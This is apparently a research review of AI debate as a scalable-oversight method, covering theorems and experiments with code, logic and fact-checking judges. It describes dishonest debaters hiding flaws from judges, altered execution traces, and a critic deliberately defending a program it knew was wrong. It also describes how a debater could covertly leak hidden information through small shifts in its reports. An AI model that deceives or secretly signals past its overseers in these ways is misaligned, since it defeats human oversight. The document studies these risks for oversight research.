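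Suppose Alice, with no opponent, claims that a careful reader would approve all of a million clauses, when the reader would reject one. The judge can only ask the reader about individual clauses, so if it picks 100 at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the one the reader would reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false when the computation can consult a black box.

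Adding an opponent restores the guarantee, because Bob names the bad clause, the judge asks the reader about it, and Alice's claim fails. Halving needs only a judge who can carry out one step, so it works equally well when that step is asking a person a question.

In the simplest protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, Alice writes out the full execution trace, the record of what happened at each step. Bob names an entry that he says is wrong, and the judge redoes that step from the earlier entries it depends on, without any rounds of halving. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater can always win using about T log T basic operations, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For T = 2²⁰, that is about 21 million operations, up to a constant factor. The number of times the judge consults human judgement does not grow with T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues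 call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the original theory of Irving and colleagues, the honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps.

The theorem applies only if the debaters can write out a complete argument that people could check step by step, given enough time. The debaters must also predict accurately how a person would answer at each step, because the developer can't ask a person every time.

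The proofs also treat human answers as correct by definition. Suppose instead that the judge is wrong about one step in a thousand, and that Alice's trace of a million steps is correct. The judge would reject about a thousand correct steps, and Bob would need to find only one of them to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

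### Judgements that vary from person to person

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for an oracle that answers yes with some probability. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and wants to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and says three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

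The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer can change when the probabilities of individual judgements change slightly. It does not grow with the length of the task. For K = 1, the published protocol's constants give about 20 million ratings of the one disputed question, and the raters' share must fall within 1/600 of Alice's figure. A tighter analysis might lower these numbers, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised in Lean uses somewhat different constants.

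Some tasks also have a large K. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 clauses are. If each clause's chance of approval drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them pass drops to about 37%. K is about 1,000 here, so collecting a number of ratings proportional to K² would take far more work than having people read every clause. The theorem saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

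### What code execution replaces

A judge with a computer can run the mechanical steps itself, so the debaters don't need to narrow the dispute to a single instruction. At a billion steps a second, the judge could run all 2²⁰ steps of the earlier example in about a millisecond, without any debate. Halving the disputed stretch becomes useful when the full run would take too long. A run of 2⁵⁰ steps would take the same machine 13 days, but after 20 rounds of halving only 2³⁰ steps remain in dispute, and the judge can run those in about a second.

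The assumption that an honest debater can find the error is also more realistic for program runs than for arguments in ordinary language. Bob can rerun the program and compare the two traces, which takes computing time but no insight, whereas he has to understand an argument to find its false step.

The human still has to answer the questions that call for judgement. In the caffeine example, the judge can rerun the statistical analysis, but the human has to decide whether a study is flawed. The human may also have to decide whether the plan makes sense. If Alice writes the plan herself, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her to justify it step by step, and Bob can dispute any step of the justification.

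When people answer fewer questions, Bob has fewer human errors to exploit. If only 100 of the million steps need human judgement and people misjudge one in a thousand, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of their answers is wrong. If people judged every step, hundreds of their answers would almost certainly be wrong.

Tools could also help after training, when no human rates the debates. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scheme, the user then trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. If Bob's objection is about a program's output, software could check the objection automatically.

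### A pull request and one library call

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dispute about software might narrow. One debater writes a large pull request (a proposed code change), and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library of ready-made code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the system customers use runs a different version of the library.

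The human judge can now look up the version number without reading the rest of the pull request. If the reviewer is right about the version, the coder can no longer rely on that documentation. The function could still be correct, since both versions may handle this call the same way.

A judge who can execute code would do better to run the function on the reviewer's input with the production version installed. That one run makes the trace, the documentation and the argument about versions unnecessary. If the judge installs the documented version by mistake, the run may support the wrong debater, and repeating it will give the same misleading result.

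Even a correct run shows only what the function returns. If the instructions for the pull request are vague, a person still has to decide what it should return. The reviewer also had to find an input that produced a counterexample.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The reviewer in that example knew which step to check, but in an obfuscated argument, Alice breaks a false claim into parts so that neither debater can tell which part is false. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know x isn't prime, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But Bob would have to factor x to know which interval to dispute. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end with the judge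 dividing x by a number that isn't a factor and ruling for Alice.

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also appeared naturally in earlier experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, so Bob can check it with similar effort. For this claim, the full list of divisions would be far too long to write. For the pull request, the coder would have to explain in detail how and why every piece of the code works. A judge with tools could run the Miller–Rabin test, but nobody has a comparable test for the claim that a large program has no security flaws.

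In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part, and so on, until human judgement settles the last one. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was. If one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a probability of 0.9. Alice will probably pick a true part, on which Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01.

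Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit what a dishonest Alice gains, on average, with effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the parts and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. A coder could make an argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. A correct argument may still lose if it depends on a delicate chain of claims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

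The guarantee may be too weak to train on when arguments are deep. Stability has a parameter ρ, and the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) when the argument has d levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ = 4 for the claim that a majority of studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. With ten such levels, the guaranteed reward is about one in four million, while the reward in a single round can be as high as 1. The bound on the estimator's extra effort also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

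### How many bits the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well.

The proofs model a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name the gate. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

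The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on what it has read so far, has at most about 2^ℓ positions it could read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one, so it has to read at least log₂ n bits. Choosing at random would save the judge about three bits at most. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

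Their method takes about 43 queries for a computation with a trillion gates, which is still very few. They conclude that an input of a million bits requires only about 20, regardless of how complex the problem is, but that figure is the lower bound.

These counts are a poor guide to how long a person would need. The judge in the theorem knows the whole circuit and only has to apply the rule for one gate, whereas a person may need an hour of background reading to understand one disputed sentence of a legal argument. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can always fill in every gate and Bob can always find a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so few queries, and whether the result holds when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't use. The theorem's model fits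 program runs better, because a judge's tool needs only a step number and a few memory values.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies competing provers to a different problem. A researcher has to choose between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. The researcher can run the models but not inspect them, and finding the true answer for one protein takes an expensive experiment. Two provers offer to help, and at least one is honest.

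To compare the models' error rates to within one percentage point, the researcher needs on the order of 10,000 random test cases. The researcher sends these to both provers, who report each model's prediction and the true result for each case. If the reports differ, the researcher checks one difference and then relies on the prover who was right about it. The check requires an experiment only if the difference concerns a true result, so the researcher runs at most one experiment instead of thousands.

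The provers still need to know the true results. Language models without laboratory data would have to guess, and a prover that guessed correctly on the checked protein might be wrong about many of the others. The experiments must also give exact answers, or two honest provers could report different measurements of the same protein.

When both models are almost always right, a random sample may miss the few inputs on which they differ. Canetti and colleagues solve this problem with halving. One prover states a total over all possible inputs, such as the number on which the models disagree, and a separate total for each half. The other prover picks a half with a false total, and they repeat this on that half until one input remains for the researcher to check. These totals let the researcher sample at random from only the inputs on which the models disagree. When every error counts equally,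 the chosen model's error rate is then very likely to be at most 1 + ε times the better model's, where ε can be as small as the researcher likes. The researcher still needs only one query to the true answer.

The honest prover may have to examine every possible input, and 60 yes-or-no features allow more than 10¹⁸ inputs. Canetti and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about hard problems, that no general method with this guarantee can avoid exponential work, even if the provers can read the models' code. They find an efficient method for models that each depend on only a few known features, but a large neural network is unlikely to meet that condition.

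### Accurate evidence with a second message

A debater can also win with accurate evidence and still use the debate for another purpose. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

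In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports how likely each judgement is, she can raise all her reports slightly if some hidden hypothesis is true and lower them slightly if it is false. Against an honest opponent, shifts below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, change her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information revealed about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to TΔ², where T is the number of steps and Δ is the size of the shift, until a substantial part of it has been revealed.

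For K = 1, the limit on the shift is 1/2,400. Ignoring constant factors, the debate would need almost six million steps to reveal much information, and at 1,000 steps the formula would guarantee only a negligible amount. Debaters who use ordinary language have far more freedom, because they also choose the wording, the order and the evidence. The theorem is about disclosure, not deception, so what the judge learns about the hypothesis may be true.

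As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a series of small shifts in the same direction, as well as to a single large error. With d = 150 and a window of 10,000 steps, this catches steady shifts of 1/15,000 or more. But the judge then has to audit the whole window, which loses much of the benefit of checking only one step.

Code execution gives debaters less freedom to shade their reports. Holland and colleagues note that nearly deterministic steps leave little room for such shifts, and a debater who changes the output of a deterministic program is wrong. But a debater can often choose among several correct answers. In another of their examples, a program searches a list at random until it finds any marked entry. A hidden fact determines which half of the list contains three quarters of the marked entries. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but three times out of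 four the program returns one from the half that reveals the hidden fact. A critic who knows many inputs on which a program fails can likewise choose which one to name, and the judge's tool will confirm any of them.

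## Experiments on code, logic and mathematics

In 2024, researchers at New York University tested debate on questions that any computer could have answered in under a second. The judges, who couldn't program, saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function gives. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that the group wanted judges who lacked understanding, not just access to a story that only the debaters could read, because future AI systems may understand things that no human expert does.

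The judges could question the debaters and use a Bing search box, but they could not run code. The true outputs came from test cases in public datasets, and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect outputs. Each of the two pilots had five judges, who each judged two debates and two consultancies, for a total of ten of each per pilot.

In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy functions. The judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and in all 10 consultancies. Both wrong verdicts concerned the same function, which takes a number and a base and looks like a routine for writing the number in that base, but subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. Given the number 8 and base 3, it finds a remainder of 2 for 8, 5 and 2, and returns 222, while the correct conversion is 22. A debater who mistakes the function for the familiar routine can sound as convincing as one who follows the code, but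 running the function once would show which of them is right.

Web search was a poor substitute. In several cases the judges searched only for a variable's name, not realising that the programmer had made it up.

The second pilot used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus, and the model's prompt included a recorded execution trace of each function. For the side defending the wrong answer, another copy of Claude 3 Opus altered the trace to fit that answer. Either side could now quote values from a trace, and the judge had no way to tell a genuine trace from an altered one. One judge believed a consultant because it gave the same list of values however the judge put the question, but a consultant with an altered trace could be just as consistent. The judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

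The researchers do not count this against debate. They wanted to test whether debate protects people from a persuasive expert who is lying, and the high scores for consultancy showed that their models did not lie persuasively. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely. One consultant claimed that some abstract logic in the function made the text "Hello world" pass a test for sentences starting with "I". Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On hard questions, the side with the correct answer also made too many mistakes. The samples were very small, and over both pilots, debate and consultancy differed by three verdicts out of 20.

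*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on those tasks than in the experiments with hidden stories, and little or no advantage when the judge could see all the material.

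### A negative result and some faulty tests

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published a mostly negative result in *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight*. Their debaters wrote their own solutions and chose their own positions. In one format, two debaters each submitted a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The judge read the solutions and speeches. Afterwards, the experimenters used PyTest, which runs tests on code, to decide which solutions were correct.

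Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally well in four and better in one. The gap was largest for the GPT-5 models on code. When both solutions failed the tests, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two consultancies. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw the solutions without any speeches. Elasky and Nakasako blame credulous judges. They suggest that two confident debaters who answer each other's objections leave the impression that one of them must be right.

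The later paper by Elasky and colleagues attributes the problem to the tests and the task descriptions. Its reviewers, mostly other language models, checked all 1,140 tasks in the BigCodeBench coding benchmark and flagged 646. In one task, a program had to produce a series with one entry for each day in a date range, including both end dates. There are ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine entries. Both debaters returned ten and the judge accepted both answers, which the scoring counted as two errors.

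Faulty tests affect consultancy too, so they explain the gap only if debate made the judge more willing to accept solutions that fit the instructions but fail the tests. That is possible, since two debaters who defend the same natural reading of the instructions make it look stronger. The February post says the experiment used a repaired version of the tasks, but the later paper says it used the original.

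Faulty tests also can't explain the results on ARC-AGI, a set of logic puzzles where an answer is right only if it matches a grid exactly. With one GPT-5 proposer and a critic, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Debate did better only when each speaker drafted four speeches and used the highest-scoring one, which made the judge right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy.

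### A critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues then ran a larger study of proposer-critic debate with stronger models. They used 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unknown change, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

The proposer writes an answer, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. Each then makes two speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer in both formats. The proposer and the critic both win if the answer is right and the critic says so, so the game is not zero-sum.

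No judge in this study ran any code, and the paper describes no execution tool for the debaters. The experimenters ran hidden tests to score the programs. Under its instructions, the judge could reject a program only by naming a failing input and tracing the wrong output. Running the code provides this kind of evidence, but the judge had to produce it by reading the code and working out each step in text.

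The study scores judges by macro-F1, which averages their F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers with equal weight. The F1 score for incorrect answers combines the share of incorrect answers the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are right. The score for correct answers is calculated the same way from the answers it accepts. About 74% of the programs by the largest Qwen model were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would be right 74% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 42 out of 100, because it would score zero on incorrect programs.

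The table gives the results for all five pairs of models. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had done some checking of its own.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Wrong answers accepted, as % of all answers (consultancy → debate) | Judge did its own check (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 99% → 98% |
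| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 13.5 → 13.5 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3 → 14.9 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges mainly by reducing false acceptances, in which a judge rules that a wrong answer is correct. These errors matter most if the verdicts serve as rewards, because the model then learns to produce more wrong answers of the same kind. In the first pair, the judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and about 33% after debate, and its overall error rate fell from 19.5% to 12.1%. The gain in macro-F1 is almost twice this 7.4-point drop because the improvement came almost entirely on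 wrong programs, which are a quarter of the programs but count for half of the score.

Later speeches rarely changed the judge's verdict. Elasky and colleagues also tried a short version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of the questions.

The paper attributes debate's failure in the other two pairs to two conditions that debate needs to work. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the gpt-oss models, the critic was slightly worse than a judge who saw only the answer, and with the smaller Qwen models it was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. In both failed pairs, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's view instead.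 When the gpt-oss judge saw only the critic's opening statement, it did its own checking in 16% of its correct verdicts.

With only five pairs, these conditions are hard to separate from general ability, and Elasky and colleagues present them as a hypothesis. The figures on checking are also rough, because they come from a questionnaire that Claude Opus filled in after reading samples of the verdicts, and no human checked its work. A judge's checking could also be superficial. In one case, a judge retraced the three sample inputs from the problem and one trivial case, marked everything as correct and accepted a program that was wrong.

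### Two cases and their transcripts

The paper's main success story is about that program. The problem asks for a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything that branches off from it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has n points and the other n − 1 subtrees have one each. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n.

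According to the paper, the critic pointed out this bound, and the judge then tested the program with n = 3 and s = 3. The program output that such a tree exists and printed one whose total is 5. The judge had accepted the program when shown it alone, but rejected it after this test.

The full transcript, printed in the same paper, differs from this account. The critic's official position was that the program was correct, but its first speech included reasoning that it should have kept private. In that reasoning, the critic derived the bound of 2n − 1 and found that the program gives a wrong answer for n = 2 and s = 2. It then cited an instruction never to change its position and decided to keep defending the program. The judge may have taken the bound from this passage or found it independently. It traced its own counterexample and marked both the proposer and the critic wrong.

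In the opening statement, the critic also wrongly said that for n = 6 and s = 15 the program prints 1 1 2 3 4, a list giving the parent of each point after the first. The printed code gives 1 1 3 3 5, because it numbers new points one too high. Both lists describe valid trees, but for n = 3 and s = 6 the same mistake makes point 3 its own parent, so the result is not a tree. Neither the debaters nor the judge mentioned this second bug, which a single run on that input would have exposed.

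The paper's main example of failure comes from the gpt-oss models. The problem is to find the smallest number of grid points to block so that nobody can walk, one step at a time, from inside a circle of radius n to outside it. The program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four. This gives the right answers for the problem's three examples, which are 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3.

The code in the transcript handles n = 0 correctly, with a special case that prints 1. The paper says that the program fails for n = 0, as the critic claimed, and that the judge invented the special case to dismiss the objection. But the critic had misread the code, as the judge said. It attacked a program that simply multiplies n by four, which nobody had submitted, and in its last speech it even gave the proposer's formula as the correct answer.

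Accepting the program was still wrong, because for n = 4 it prints 16 and the right answer is 20. Each of the four half-axes has a pair of neighbouring points, such as (4, 0) and (5, 0), with one inside the circle and one outside. Each quarter of the circle has four more such pairs. In the first quarter they are (3, 1) and (4, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 4), and (1, 3) and (1, 4). These 20 pairs have no points in common, and each needs at least one blocked point, so 16 blocked points cannot be enough.

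Running the program would have shown the judge only that it prints 16. In the tree problem, the judge can recognise a wrong output by adding up the subtree sizes, but in this problem it also needs the list of pairs or some other way to find the right number. The judge did write a table of expected answers, with 64 for n = 10, but the 64 came only from the disputed formula.

The average results do not depend on these two cases, because answers were checked against hidden tests and answer grids. The explanation for those results depends on them more, because Elasky and colleagues took some of their case descriptions, and their figures on how often judges did their own checking, from the reviews by Claude Opus. If a review can miss three lines of code, some of the fall from 82% to 31% may be due to reviewer error.

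The paper's successful logic case follows the same pattern as the tree problem. The critic officially endorsed a wrong grid after considering, then dropping, the objection that it contained the input grid twice. The judge took up the objection, found that each training example contained its input only once, and rejected the answer. A short script could confirm the duplication, but it could not show that the unknown rule forbids it.

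### Traces that nobody ran

Elasky and colleagues conclude that readers who don't run a program can easily believe a made-up trace of it. In one debate about a tournament problem, the program was correct and passed all ten hidden tests. The critic traced the program on the problem's first example but left out a line that lowers a counter, and got −1 instead of the expected 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated its trace. Running the program on that example would have printed 3 and settled the dispute, because the problem gives the expected output.

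Judges also made up traces. In another debate, both debaters rightly called a program correct, but the judge overruled them. It claimed that one line would overwrite the last entry in a list, although the line before it prevents that. The judge then traced one example twice and got two different results, 1121212 and 1111122, neither of which matches the program's real output, 1121122.

Critics wrongly objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, but in only 0.8% to 1.7% of the logic debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule for a puzzle is harder to make plausible because everyone can compare it with several solved examples. A false program trace comes with no such examples, so nothing contradicts it unless someone runs the program.

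A judge with an interpreter would therefore be much harder to fool with invented failures, but those are a small part of the problem. For the larger Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B, the reviewer found a wrong trace behind 65% to 85% of the false objections, and these cases made up 2% or 3% of all critiques. Critics more often missed real bugs, endorsing a wrong program in 7.2% of debates with the larger Qwen model and 17.3% with gpt-oss-120B. Running the program exposes a missed bug only if someone tries an input that triggers it.

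### How much of the gain comes from extra computation

A debate uses two speakers and a consultancy uses one, so debate might do better only because it produces more text. Elasky and colleagues tested this on code by adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. Macro-F1 rose by 2 points with the larger Qwen models, a gain that may be due to chance, and fell by almost 6 points with the smaller ones.

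In the three successful pairs, the gain from debate did not come from using more tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). For the larger Qwen models, the short version of debate used about 30,600 tokens per problem, compared with 38,000 for consultancy. It cost 2.1 cents instead of 3.5 and scored 85 in macro-F1 instead of 69. In both logic pairs, the short debate also used fewer tokens than consultancy and led to fewer errors.

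Debate's advantage over consultancy on code shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 when Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a better judge, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model that had also played the debaters. This judge scored 80.5 after consultancy, compared with 69.2 for the smaller judge, while the score after debate hardly changed.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own check, which made the smaller Qwen judge reject many correct programs after a consultancy. With a simpler prompt, the advantage of debate for that judge was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. With the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse with the simpler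 prompt in every format.

Much of the gain from debate therefore came from giving the judge a stronger model's verdict. The critic's yes-or-no verdicts would have scored about 86 on the code problems without a judge, slightly more than the 83 the smaller judge scored after the full debate. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly.

A judge is needed because the stronger model might not be trustworthy, but this study hardly tests that case. Nobody had trained the critics to deceive, and the rules rewarded them for being right. The judges' reliance on them did little harm because the critics were usually honest and often correct. The same reliance would be dangerous with a critic that deliberately invents traces, and the ability to run the program would matter more.

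### Right sums and wrong problems

Elasky and colleagues also held some trial debates about mathematics but left them out of their main results. In one, the proposer had to find how many sweets a group of 25 students would need. It added the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic called the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. Any calculator would confirm that 24 × 25 / 2 = 300, but the official answer is different because the proposer had misread what the problem asked for.

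In another debate, the proposer reached the right final number but claimed without proof that the best sequence falls by equal steps. The critic accepted this claim, then checked the sums that followed from it. A tool that compares final answers would pass this solution, although neither debater had proved the step it depends on.

Memorised answers could have explained such cases. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tests this with olympiad problems that had appeared only in the previous few months. The models still reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. Refuting a step in such a solution doesn't show that the answer is wrong, so the judge can't use the objection to judge the answer. The researchers plan to move to problems where a marking scheme gives credit for each step.

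Programs can settle more of a mathematics problem if someone first translates the problem into code. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate existing competition problems. The model writes a template for the question, a generator that picks suitable numbers, and a program that computes the answer. The researchers' software runs the program, so the model never has to solve the new problem itself.

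When a new problem keeps the original calculation and changes only the numbers or wording, the software can test the program on the original problem, whose answer is known. Experts with doctorates later solved 220 such problems without seeing the code and accepted every one. Only 11 simply restated the original.

The harder problems change the calculation, so they have no known answer to compare with, and Cheng and colleagues use a judge instead. The judge sees the question five times in random order, twice with the program's answer and three times with an altered one, and says each time whether the answer is right. The problem passes if the judge is right at least four times. A judge guessing at random would pass a problem 19% of the time. On 50 problems that Cheng and colleagues used to set the threshold, the judge wrongly passed one and wrongly rejected three.

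The experts were much less satisfied with these harder problems, accepting 75.4% of 2,299 at the first attempt. Some programs mishandled a boundary case, some questions could mean two different things but the code computed only one answer, and some choices of numbers made the problem trivial. All of these programs had run without an error. The researchers then corrected the faulty code, wording or number ranges, which raised the share of usable problems to 95.1%.

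## Experiments with retrieved and fixed evidence

The search box in the New York University code debates helped little. In a 2026 experiment, judges made more mistakes with a source that could answer factual questions about the case than without one.

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, and prepared 106 questions about them. Each question had a plausible wrong answer and a correct one that depended on several facts in the description. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers in three statements each. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw the debate but not the description.

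After the debate, the judge could ask an oracle a limited number of questions about what the debaters had said. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that could read the description and was instructed to answer "yes" if the text supported a statement, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The researcher ran three debates on each question, 318 in all, and varied how many questions the judge could ask. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

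| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | not tested |

The larger judge made 6 mistakes without the oracle, 28 when it could ask one question, 30 with two and 17 with five. The smaller judge made 59 without the oracle, and 68, 83 and 73 with the same question limits. The difference between 59 and 68 could be chance, but neither judge did better with one, two or five questions than with none. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that more questions solve the problem, because a judge that errs 1.9% of the time would get all 39 of 39 independent debates right almost half the time.

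The researcher then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle and wrongly with it. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 weight units of iron without dispute. The text stated that the Directorate paid, but not whether there was a dispute. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", which made the honest debater look wrong.

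The smaller judge usually went wrong in another way. In about 80% of its cases, it asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as a reason to accept the dishonest debater's answer.

The researcher doubts that the first failure reveals anything deep about debate, since a better oracle might prevent it. The second was already fairly rare with the larger judge. But people also misread fact checks and trust speakers who make true but irrelevant remarks, so more capable judges may still have the problem.

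A better oracle would probably have prevented most, but not all, of the larger judge's new mistakes. When it could ask two questions, this judge got at least 24 debates wrong that it had got right without asking any. If 60% of those mistakes came from the oracle's wrong answers, about 10 had other causes.

The judge also gave the oracle too much weight. Without the oracle, it was right in 312 debates and wrong in 6, or odds of 52 to 1. In a typical debate, then, a single "no" from the oracle should reverse the verdict only if the oracle is more than 52 times as likely to say "no" when the debater is defending the wrong answer as when it is defending the right one. An oracle that wrongly rejects one true statement in 50 can't reach that ratio, because even if it rejected everything a dishonest debater said, the ratio would be only 50.

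Some of the disputes depended more on judgement than on facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. The correct answer was "strengthened", because the country's new iron industry had outgrown its old bronze production and the rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. In the researcher's published sample debate, the dishonest debater admitted that iron output had overtaken bronze and that the rival had lost tolls, but argued that the new industry had been costly and the lost tolls were temporary. Even if the oracle had confirmed both facts, that argument would still have needed an answer.

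The debaters never saw the oracle's replies. If they had, the honest debater could have pointed out that the text didn't mention any dispute over the penalty. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether an opponent makes a judge more or less vulnerable to a bad look-up.

### Agents that search as they argue

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the search tools to the debaters. Two language-model agents decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. One searches a store of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each search returns the three most relevant documents.

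In the first round, each agent writes a search query from the claim alone, reads the documents it finds and gives an answer with reasons. From the second round on, it also sees the other agent's last answer and may write a new query. For example, if one agent says a politician never held a certain office, the other can search for that office by name. Earlier systems with retrieval fetched their documents once, before the discussion began.

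A language model scores every answer for faithfulness and relevance. For faithfulness, it splits the answer into separate statements and checks whether each one follows from the documents the agent retrieved. The score is the share of statements that do. For relevance, the model writes several questions that the answer could fit, and software measures how close they are in meaning to the original question.

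The exchange ends once the agents agree and both score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. If this hasn't happened by the last round, another language model acts as judge and decides, with access to the whole discussion, the retrieved documents and the scores.

On four fact-checking benchmarks, Jeong and colleagues report gains of up to 35.5% over a debate system without retrieval and up to 5.5% over one that retrieves documents once. The 5.5% figure is the better estimate of what the new design adds, since much of the 35.5% could come from having documents to read. That figure still combines the effects of new queries, a second search tool and the scores. They also report that the system remained robust on medical questions when they changed the search tools and the documents.

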